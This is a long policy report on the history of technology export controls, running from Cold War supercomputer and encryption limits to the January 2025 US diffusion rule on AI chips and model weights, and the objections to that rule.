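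Many important applications were already beyond any control. Goodman and colleagues concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a basic nuclear weapon. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. From 1996, a military buyer in China could get a computer with more than twice that performance without a licence. A limit near the frontier denies a rival only the applications that need frontier machines, so older applications remain available however dangerous they are.

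GAO thought the study's case was weak because it gave no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not assess what countries of concern could do with them, although that assessment was part of the assignment. The principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. GAO also found that officials could not explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS when the study had called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

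The Bureau of Export Administration and GAO disagreed about what it meant for a computer to be "available." In May 1998 the bureau said that the 1995 prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely sold by 1997 had proved correct. A few months later GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy such machines from foreign sources without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules, while Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Both claims can be true, because a product may be common on the world market and still be hard for a particular buyer to get if the main suppliers cooperate.

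The sequel, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. The authors found plenty of military applications, but it was getting harder to find any that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern and impossible to pursue properly on uncontrolled machines.

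### Clusters and the 2006 change of metric

Buyers could also get around a limit on individual computers by connecting several together. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit for tier 3 was 28,000. One Indian facility on the Entity List advertised its own clustered design. However, officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, and Goodman and colleagues had found that some tasks could not be split among machines with slow connections. GAO still concluded that the control system was ineffective, and that raising the limit would not fix a measure that ignored clustering.

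The 40 or so members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a new measure of computer performance in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law the following April. The formula expresses performance in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts trillions of floating-point operations (calculations with fractional numbers) per second, including only those at 64 bits or more, and multiplies the result by a weight. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for others.

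The new limit was 0.75 WT, which an ordinary cluster reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. It was therefore three times stricter for vector machines, which only a few companies could make. The old formula had counted short operations that cheap chips did very quickly, which exaggerated the chips' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. In Goodman's terms, the new formula gave more weight to whether the government could control a machine and a little less to its speed.

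The new threshold was as hard to justify as earlier ones. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found no documented reason for choosing 0.75 over other candidates. Commerce had licensed 29 computers, with extensive conditions, since the 2002 increase, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence under the new threshold. The Defense Department replied that it was impractical to assess every military use, because there were too many and computers changed too fast. That is probably true, but the department was also admitting that nobody could say exactly what the limit was preventing. Wassenaar agreed to raise the limit again in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

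### Encryption keys

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

The United States wanted to be able to read foreign messages, so it restricted exports of strong encryption. From 1992, software companies could get quick approval for products that used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its market-leading web browser at home and a 40-bit version abroad.

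Faster computers had made the speed limit too strict, because it began to cover ordinary machines. They also undermined the limit on key length, because the products it allowed were no longer secure enough to be useful to customers. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. This gave foreign companies a good reason to buy encryption from other suppliers.

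In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the EAR. For the next two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The US government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), also used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, cracked a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

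That December the Wassenaar states, then 33, agreed to stop controlling encryption with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, but kept controls on longer keys. This gave the United States the common limit it had wanted, but it soon relaxed its own rules. Online trade needed strong encryption, foreign competitors were selling it, and American courts were hearing claims that source code was protected speech. From January 2000 American companies could export products with any key length to non-government customers in most countries after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Wassenaar dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market products at the end of 2000.

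The 56-bit threshold is still on the control list, but exceptions cover most commercial products. Key length was a poor basis for control because a programmer could increase it by changing a few lines of code, whereas a faster computer needed better chips. The computing power used to train an AI model is more like computer speed, because nobody can increase it by editing a file, but the finished weights are as easy to copy as an encryption program.

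### From chips to training runs

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a licence requirement for AI chips going to China that met two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both, since it could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and transfer 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast at arithmetic but transferred only 400 gigabytes per second.

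In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer test. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had enough performance per square millimetre. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise combine many smaller chips, much as they had once clustered computers. A lower tier of controls began at 2,400 for some less dense chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just below that threshold.

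On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations.

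The order gave no derivation for 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, had already used the number as an example of a possible regulatory threshold. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The order's threshold was about five times that and was aimed at the next generation of models. It was meant to apply only until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, which the department would then update. Commerce had not finished a permanent reporting rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

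The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set a threshold ten times lower than the American order's. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and assessing its risks. The developer can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Neither the American order nor the European Act required anyone to get an export licence.

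### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model from two numbers: its parameters, which are essentially its weights, and the tokens it trained on. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The usual formula, which Kaplan and colleagues popularised in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

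The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer first multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. This is nine times the European threshold but just under the American one of 10^26. The developer could use another 1.6 trillion tokens without crossing the American threshold.

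This example assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula then counts only those. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 9 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, so a developer this close to a legal limit would need to check its records.

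### The original case for compute

One reason for basing thresholds on training compute was that developers can tell before a large training run whether it will cross one, because they have to reserve chips and budget for it in advance. They can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then somebody could already have stolen the weights.

Compute also tracked capability fairly well. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting the next token fell smoothly as training compute grew. Under their fitted curve, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent when the developer divides it well between model size and data. Successive models in OpenAI's GPT series had used far more compute and become much more useful, even though this reduction in error seems modest.

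A high threshold also exempted small developers. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, uses 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Very few organisations could spend that much on one model in 2023, so the government would only have to deal with a handful of companies.

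There was already good evidence that compute was an imperfect measure of capability. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Both used roughly the same amount of compute. Developers could evidently get more capability from the same number of operations by training a smaller model on more data, and a fixed compute threshold would not account for that improvement.

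Supporters of compute thresholds therefore mostly recommended them as a first filter, to pick out models that deserved closer examination. Under such a filter, the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to complete some paperwork, whereas the same mistake in an export rule can block a sale. The arguments for compute also did little to address Goodman's third premise, because a government may be able to measure a model's training quite precisely and still be unable to control copies of its weights. BIS nevertheless wrote the 10^26 figure into export law in January 2025.

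## The January 2025 diffusion rule and its control on model weights

BIS issued the diffusion rule a week before President Biden left office. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Most of its pages dealt with chips. For weights, BIS added an entry to the control list, a worldwide licence requirement, an exception for companies from allied countries and a foreign direct product rule. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes these as the first export controls on AI models.

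### Why BIS wanted to control weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the control in the rule's preamble. American intelligence and homeland security officials had concluded that advanced models could help people without special training make chemical or biological weapons. The models could also support cyberattacks, mass surveillance and military operations. The United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, but a country that lacked the chips to train a model could still steal or buy a trained one.

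Weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish their models' architecture and supporting code, and rivals can work out much of the rest, but producing the weights of a leading model takes several months on thousands of advanced chips. BIS also worried that a single leak would be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained one copy could keep using all the model's capabilities, and the government would struggle to stop further copies.

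BIS made the control worldwide because goods can be diverted through third countries. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in places where the controls did not apply, and it expected weights to be even harder to contain. It also hoped that if the newest weights spread in stages, officials would have time to learn what each generation of models could do and develop safeguards before the next stage. This old argument for delay has the weakness discussed earlier, that one complete copy is enough to defeat the control.

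BIS used training compute because it considered compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and because developers set a compute budget before they start training. It said it would consider better measures if they became available. It chose 10^26 operations, a figure also used in the 2023 executive order, for two reasons. First, weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign suppliers offered comparable models, so a lower limit would achieve little. Second, government experts agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time.

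The point about availability resembles Goodman's method for finding the lowest workable limit on computers, and outsiders could check it. The experts' judgement about danger is harder to assess because BIS published no test results for it and named no task that only models above the threshold could do. GAO had made a similar complaint about the computer limits.

### Which models the entry covered

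ECCN 4E091 covered the parameters of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, with some exclusions. BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training and treated the term as a synonym for weights. The entry did not cover training data, source code or a description of the model's architecture.

Developers had to count the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the long first phase of training, and in any later training such as fine-tuning. BIS's worked example yields the formula given earlier, six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. Developers had to count operations "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so running the same training on different chips would not change the total. The total excluded data collection and curation, as well as the computing power that customers use to run the finished model.

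A developer might have tried to stay under the threshold by training a large model, having it write a great deal of text, and training a smaller model on that text. The smaller model can pick up many of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computation. BIS addressed this in a technical note. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

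Suppose a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished text written by its own larger closed-weight model. The larger model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 2 × 10^24 to write the text. The small model's official total is 1.22 × 10^26, so the entry covers it. If the text had come from an open-weight model, the total would be 4.2 × 10^25. When several closed-weight models supplied the data, the developer added only the largest model's training operations and counted no operation twice.

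It is less clear how BIS would have treated reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the training rewards the good ones. The operations that adjust the weights clearly counted as later training. Producing the answers also takes a lot of computing power, and a developer could have argued that this was the "collection" of data and did not count. It probably did count, because the note on generated data treats different versions of the same model as one data-generating model. The entry did not mention reinforcement learning, so a developer near the threshold would have needed to ask BIS.

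### What the entry left out

The simplest exclusion was for published weights, which are outside the EAR anyway. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Among the benefits of open release, it noted that small research groups can study the safety of these models and that small companies had built many of the best translation applications on them. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring.

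BIS also excluded some closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It reasoned that no one would steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS's press release for the rule, describes this as an exclusion for closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open-weight ones.

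The legal test was a little different, because it compared amounts of compute. Under Note 2 to the entry, BIS did not control a model trained with "fewer 'operations' than the number needed, based on the most efficient 'published' methods", to produce a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", as the most advanced published one. To apply this, an exporter would have had to:

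1. Identify the most capable model whose weights anyone had published, using benchmark scores.
2. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the best training methods in the open literature.
3. Use that estimate as the threshold if it was higher than 10^26, and 10^26 if it was not.

Better training methods normally reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so the estimate would have tended to fall over time. BIS ruled this out by adding that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The threshold could therefore rise but never fall, and a strong enough open-weight model from any publisher, including a Chinese company, would have raised it.

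Because the rule compared compute, a developer with secret and very efficient training methods might have built a closed model far better than anything published while using fewer operations than the estimate, and so needed no licence. A less skilled developer might have needed a licence for a worse model that took more operations to train. The first case was plausible, because BIS conceded in the preamble that closed-weight developers had proprietary methods that got more capability from the same compute.

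Step 2 also requires estimating the cost of a hypothetical training run. BIS did not specify the benchmarks. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that evaluated models. They could also ask BIS for a ruling.

A further exclusion applied to models that a company had built on published weights, unless its additional training exceeded the greater of 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The percentage is a share of the estimate in step 2 above. Perkins Coie describes it as a share of the "total training 'operations'", which could mean those of the company's own model. The preamble gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but the figure in the entry is the legally binding one.

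Suppose the most advanced published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the best published methods could not match it with fewer operations. The threshold for closed-weight models is then 2 × 10^26. The allowance for additional training is 25 per cent of that, or 5 × 10^25, because this is higher than 2.5 × 10^25.

| Closed-weight model | Total operations | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
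| Trained from scratch | 9 × 10^25 | No | Below 10^26 |
| Trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | Below the raised threshold of 2 × 10^26 |
| Trained from scratch | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Above the raised threshold |
| Published model plus 4 × 10^25 of private training | 2.4 × 10^26 | No | Additional training is within the allowance |
| Published model plus 6 × 10^25 of private training | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Additional training exceeds the allowance |

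Until someone published such a model, the entry would have covered the second model in the table, and the allowance would have been 2.5 × 10^25. How far the threshold would have moved depends on the models developers released in 2025 and 2026, which a later section examines.

### The licence requirement and the review policy

Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export, reexport or transfer these weights to any destination. The official reason for control was "regional stability", a general category that BIS also uses for advanced chips.

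Law firms disagree about how officials would have reviewed applications from allied countries. Perkins Coie lists only a presumption of denial, for recipients based outside the 18 favoured foreign destinations and the United States. ArentFox Schiff adds a presumption of approval for recipients based inside them. The disagreement probably comes from a contradiction in the preamble, where BIS announced a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, then on the next page promised a presumption of approval for the favoured destinations.

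The binding text, section 742.6(b)(14), sets "a presumption of denial for end users headquartered" outside the listed destinations or with an ultimate parent company based outside them, and no presumption for anyone else. Perkins Coie therefore describes the regulation correctly, while ArentFox Schiff reports a promise that BIS made in the preamble but left out of the regulation. BIS did include such a promise for chips in the same section, which gives applications from the listed destinations "a presumption of approval". A French company applying for weights had no presumption for or against it. Officials would probably have followed the preamble, but the regulation did not oblige them to.

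The presumption of denial depended on where a company was based, not where it wanted to keep the weights. An Indian company's office in Paris would have faced the presumption, while a French company's office in Mumbai would not. As the regulation was worded, even a French company's office in Shanghai would have avoided it. BIS can hardly have intended this, since the preamble describes a presumption of denial for all unlisted destinations. These gaps would have affected few transactions, because most companies from the favoured destinations could have used the licence exception instead of applying for a licence.

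### Models trained outside the United States

To stop developers from avoiding the American control on weights by training their models abroad, BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l). BIS originally designed such rules for factories, so the text refers to a "complete plant" and a "major component" of one. The usual case is a factory in Taiwan that makes chips with American equipment. For weights, the plant is the data centre, and the chips and servers are its major components.

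The rule covered a foreign-trained model above the threshold if it was trained in a data centre that used chips subject to the EAR. Many chips made abroad are subject to the EAR under another foreign direct product rule because they are made with American technology. A model trained in Abu Dhabi could therefore fall under American jurisdiction because it was trained on chips made in Taiwan but designed with American tools.

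If a company based in the United Arab Emirates had trained a closed-weight model with 3 × 10^26 operations on such chips, it would have needed a US licence to give a copy of the weights to a bank in Egypt, even if no American company took part and nothing left American territory. Officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial because the bank is based outside the listed destinations. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled hardware before exporting it would not have removed the licence requirement, since BIS specified that further training, or compressing the weights, did not change the model's status.

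BIS argued that a model trained abroad with American technology is as dangerous as one trained in the United States, and that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips. The argument holds as long as the United States and its allies dominate the supply of those chips. The rule would not have covered a developer using chips outside the EAR.

### The exception for allied companies

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only licence exception that covered these weights. It allowed companies from favoured destinations, which BIS listed in a supplement to Part 740 of the EAR, to receive them without a licence. Ten were in the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United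 States. ArentFox Schiff mistakenly leaves out France, which appears in the supplement and in both lists in the preamble.

BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures to prevent diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. It left out 17 of the European Union's 27 member states, including Poland and Portugal.

The exception was broader for weights than for chips. A company could receive chips under the exception only if it was both based and located in a listed destination. It could receive weights anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5 if it or its ultimate parent was based in a listed destination. A Japanese company could have stored an American model in Brazil, and an American developer could have kept its own weights in a data centre in Kenya to serve African customers faster. BIS explained that American developers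 might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

The company also had to keep the weights in a facility that met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of BIS's guidelines for data centres. It would have had until 15 January 2026 to comply. The main requirements, apart from the windowless rooms, guard patrols and limits on data flow described earlier, were these:

- **Paragraph 14, the building and its systems.** The data centre had to meet the security standards that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and equipment to detect tampering.
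- **Paragraph 15, the weights.** The operator had to store the weights on "dedicated devices not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations", keep logs of how people used the model, and follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems. Any interface open to the six-month extraction described earlier had to be a narrow, well-defined API that the operator had checked for weaknesses.
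- **Paragraph 18, the staff.** The operator had to vet everyone with unescorted access. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one. It also needed a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

These conditions continue to apply after the export, which addresses the main weakness of a licence for a file that anyone can copy. They would have been expensive to meet, though, and they suit a large cloud company much better than a hospital or a university. In practice, a smaller recipient would have had to rent space from an operator that already complied.

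BIS would have known little about who was using the exception. A company that received chips under it had to sign a certificate, which the exporter had to send to BIS for large orders, but the regulation had no such requirement for weights. The exporter had to judge whether the recipient's facility complied, and BIS might have learned where the copies of the weights were only if it asked to see the exporter's records.

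### Cloud providers

Another gap arose because many developers rent computing power. If the American subsidiary of an Indian company trains a model in a rented data centre in Virginia, the weights are still in the United States when the cloud provider hands them over, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent in a few hours.

BIS responded by adding a 28th item to its list of red flags. It applies when a provider supplies computing services to help train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, outside the favoured destinations. The provider should then ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that if the weights went abroad without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

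This guidance on the knowledge standard created no licence requirement of its own, but a provider that ignored the flag would have found it hard to claim later that it did not know what the customer planned to do. ArentFox Schiff thought it could be "a vast expansion" of the EAR, since it reached services that one company in the United States provides to another. The duty itself was modest, because the provider only had to ask about the customer's plans, and a customer that lied could still have taken the weights.

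### The limits on chips

The rule also required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and set quotas for most of the world. Companies from the favoured destinations could use License Exception AIA at home, while applications from Macau and Country Group D:5 still faced a presumption of denial. Every other country could receive chips with a combined performance score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which Perkins Coie puts at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. This quota doubled if the country's government gave the United States certain assurances. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips per customer per year did not count towards it. Operators that BIS had vetted in advance, called validated end users, had separate and larger limits. Those from the favoured destinations could build data centres in most countries, but with no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power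 outside the favoured group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Vetted operators from other countries could have the equivalent of about 320,000 high-end chips per country by 2027, a path that BIS designed to stay about a year behind the frontier.

### End uses and hosted access

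BIS built the rule around technical thresholds and lists of countries, but it kept the end-use controls in Part 744. Those catch-all clauses still applied to every export of weights, including exports of models below the threshold and exports to allies.

BIS went further with validated end users. Under paragraph 9 of the guidelines, an operator was "responsible for ensuring" that nobody used its chips, or any other items subject to the EAR, for three kinds of purpose:

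- activities that Part 744 restricts, such as foreign weapons programmes;
- support for military or intelligence bodies based or located in Macau or a D:5 country, or for others that BIS had warned the operator about;
- activities that enable human rights abuses or "repression of democracy", including censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data.

These terms were stricter than most ordinary catch-all clauses in that they did not depend on what the operator knew. An operator could in principle have lost its status because a customer deceived it. The human rights term was also wider than the European Union's clause on cyber-surveillance, which applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance. A validated operator that rented out ordinary AI chips for censorship would have broken the American terms. But the terms bound only operators that had applied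 for validated status. A company that received weights under License Exception AIA had to meet the three security paragraphs but had no duty under paragraph 9.

The compute threshold was also part of an end-use rule for chips. Under paragraph 7, validated operators could not train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 outside the favoured destinations without permission, or rent out computing power for a company based elsewhere to train one. They could fine-tune such a model if this took no more than 25 per cent of the original training. Companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to promise not to rent them to outsiders for such training. BIS therefore used the same threshold to decide which files needed a licence and which training runs the recipients of American chips could carry out. The threshold may be better suited to controlling training runs, because a large run takes months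 and a data centre operator can see how much computing power a customer is using, whereas copying a file leaves no such trace.

BIS said in the preamble that people around the world could continue to use even the most advanced models through hosted applications and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". Paragraph 7 expressly permitted validated operators to offer API access and to rent out computing power for inference, which means running a finished model. BIS added that it would prohibit these services only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources", so an operator in Brazil would have had the same freedom to sell access as a competitor in Texas.

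This made the control on weights much less of a burden for ordinary users. The Indian hospital in the earlier example could not easily have obtained a copy of the model, but it could have used the model through an API from the first day, although it would have had to send its patient records to someone else's computers. The Indian military laboratory could also have opened an account, unless the developer refused it or a catch-all clause applied to its work.

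## Objections, rescission and the return to end-use rules, January to July 2025

Chip makers, cloud companies and European officials criticized the diffusion rule as soon as they saw it, and Oracle did so before BIS had issued it. Nearly all of them objected to the limits on chips. The control on weights drew much less criticism, but BIS abandoned it along with the rest four months later.

### Objections to the chip limits

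On 5 January 2025, the American cloud provider Oracle published an attack on the rule by its executive vice president. Glueck (2025) argued in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that AI chips had become ordinary components of cloud services such as fraud detection and business software. He thought BIS was regulating almost all commercial cloud computing to stop a few dangerous uses. The rule would also have required validated operators to bring commercial data centres up to a security standard written for sensitive government data. Glueck complained that BIS had not consulted the industry, and he expected the rule to push much of the world towards Chinese suppliers.

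He did accept that the United States should control the use of AI chips abroad to design weapons of mass destruction or to develop frontier models. He wanted BIS to identify the operators and customers of very large data centres, which use too much electricity to hide. Oracle also had a lot to lose from the rule. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have put it over the rule's 7 per cent limit for a single country.

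Nvidia said that the rule would control technology already available in "mainstream gaming PCs". This was misleading for most of the world, because the new limits on the middle group of countries covered only data centre chips, as Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The Semiconductor Industry Association also protested, as Clarke reported in *Europe joins protests against Bidens' AI chip sales restrictions*. The critics feared that China would take the customers that American companies had to turn away. Breaking Defense (2025) compared this with the drone market, where Chinese products spread around the world after the United States limited its own exports.

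Two members of the European Commission objected on the day BIS issued the rule. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". In February, members of the European Parliament complained that the rule sorted EU countries into tiers, which threatened the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Goods normally move freely between EU countries, but a German company would have had to check American export law before moving its AI chips to Poland. The news service Science|Business reported in *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) that officials and researchers also feared for their plans to train models on European supercomputers.

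The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that Poland and other countries outside the favoured list might have to import the most advanced models instead of training their own. Harithas thought Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their exclusion because they had supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

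Malaysia probably had the most to lose commercially. CSIS cited projections that Malaysian data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. India had about 3 gigawatts planned. BIS fixed the quota per country in total computing power, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of the chips available in January 2025. The same quota would have covered only about 13,000 of the more powerful chips that Nvidia was about to release. Cold War limits on computers had also become more restrictive as computers grew more powerful.

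The new rule would have helped some countries outside the favoured group. Since 2023, buyers in the United Arab Emirates and parts of Central Asia had needed a licence for every shipment of advanced chips. The rule would have let them place small orders without a licence and given them a published process for obtaining larger ones.

### Objections to the weight control

Nvidia's statement did not mention weights, and the two commissioners complained only about chips. One likely reason is that the weight control did not yet apply to any model. Heim said in January that no publicly existing model had used more than 10^26 training operations. The rule also did not restrict API access, so most foreign customers would have noticed no difference.

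CSIS objected that the rule gave developers in the middle group a reason to choose open weights, which could benefit China, the largest contributor to open-weight AI. A developer in that group that trained a model on American chips would have needed a US licence to export the weights, unless it published them.

Harithas saw a practical limit to this effect. Few of these countries had enough chips for a training run above the threshold, so a developer would have had to rent them from a cloud provider. The provider had no way to verify a promise to publish the weights afterwards and might have refused the job. He thought a shift towards smaller, efficient open models was more likely, which would have put even more capable AI outside the control.

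Christopher Kanan, an AI professor at the University of Rochester, objected to the threshold. In a comment to BIS that he reposted on the forum Hacker News as chriskanan, he called it a mistake to assume that scaling up a model automatically makes it dangerous. BIS had published no test results that it could have used to rebut him. Both objections would have applied equally if BIS had dropped every chip quota.

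### The case for the rule

Policy researchers who supported the rule were concerned about diversion. Controls that named only China and a few other countries could be evaded in two obvious ways. Smugglers could buy chips in a third country and take them into China, or a Chinese company could use chips abroad over the internet. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of Oracle and Google's cloud businesses, and that Chinese companies were behind much of the data centre construction in Malaysia. BIS had too few staff to inspect data centres everywhere, so supporters wanted a system that tracked large shipments from the start.

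Anthropic, an AI developer, made the same argument in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to BIS on 29 April. It cited a Singaporean prosecution over an alleged $390 million scheme to supply servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which was relevant evidence if the prosecutors were right. Its example of a smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea was much weaker, because those chips were worth $12 million in total, or about $230 each, while an advanced AI chip cost around $30,000.

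The argument about theft applied more directly to weights. Heim compared stealing weights to stealing chips, because a thief with the finished model doesn't need the hardware that trained it. American companies wanted to run their models in places like Saudi Arabia to give local customers faster service, which meant storing valuable weights there. Heim called the rule's explicit security requirements for weights unprecedented. These requirements would have made theft harder whether or not 10^26 was the right threshold.

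Supporters also saw the rule as a source of bargaining power. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) called computing power a "strategic leverage point". A company in the middle group that wanted a large data centre would have had to meet American security terms and reduce its dependence on Chinese suppliers. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, doubted that such companies could go elsewhere. In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), she pointed out that Western governments had spent eight or nine years discussing their dependence on Chinese minerals without doing much to end it. Heim had found in a database of AI models that only two of the roughly 250 with known hardware had used Huawei's chips.

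This was good evidence that China could not quickly replace American chips. It gave less support to the control on weights, because customers who could not get an American model could already download a Chinese one. Harithas also expected the leverage to fade, because wealthy countries that disliked depending on American permission would invest in alternatives.

Egan also argued that the diffusion rule was more open than private negotiation, which the Biden administration had used to set the terms for Microsoft's data centre deal with G42, an Emirati AI company, because any company could read the rule's conditions in advance. She conceded that the rule might damage trust in the United States as a supplier.

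Anthropic was unusual in asking for controls that would have applied to its own products. It recommended keeping the rule, making it stricter for chips and adding "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It wanted BIS to allow larger chip quotas for countries that signed agreements with the United States to align their export controls with American ones and act against smuggling. The company also had commercial reasons, since American developers were short of chips and the rule would have kept more chips in the United States.

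### The announcement of 13 May 2025

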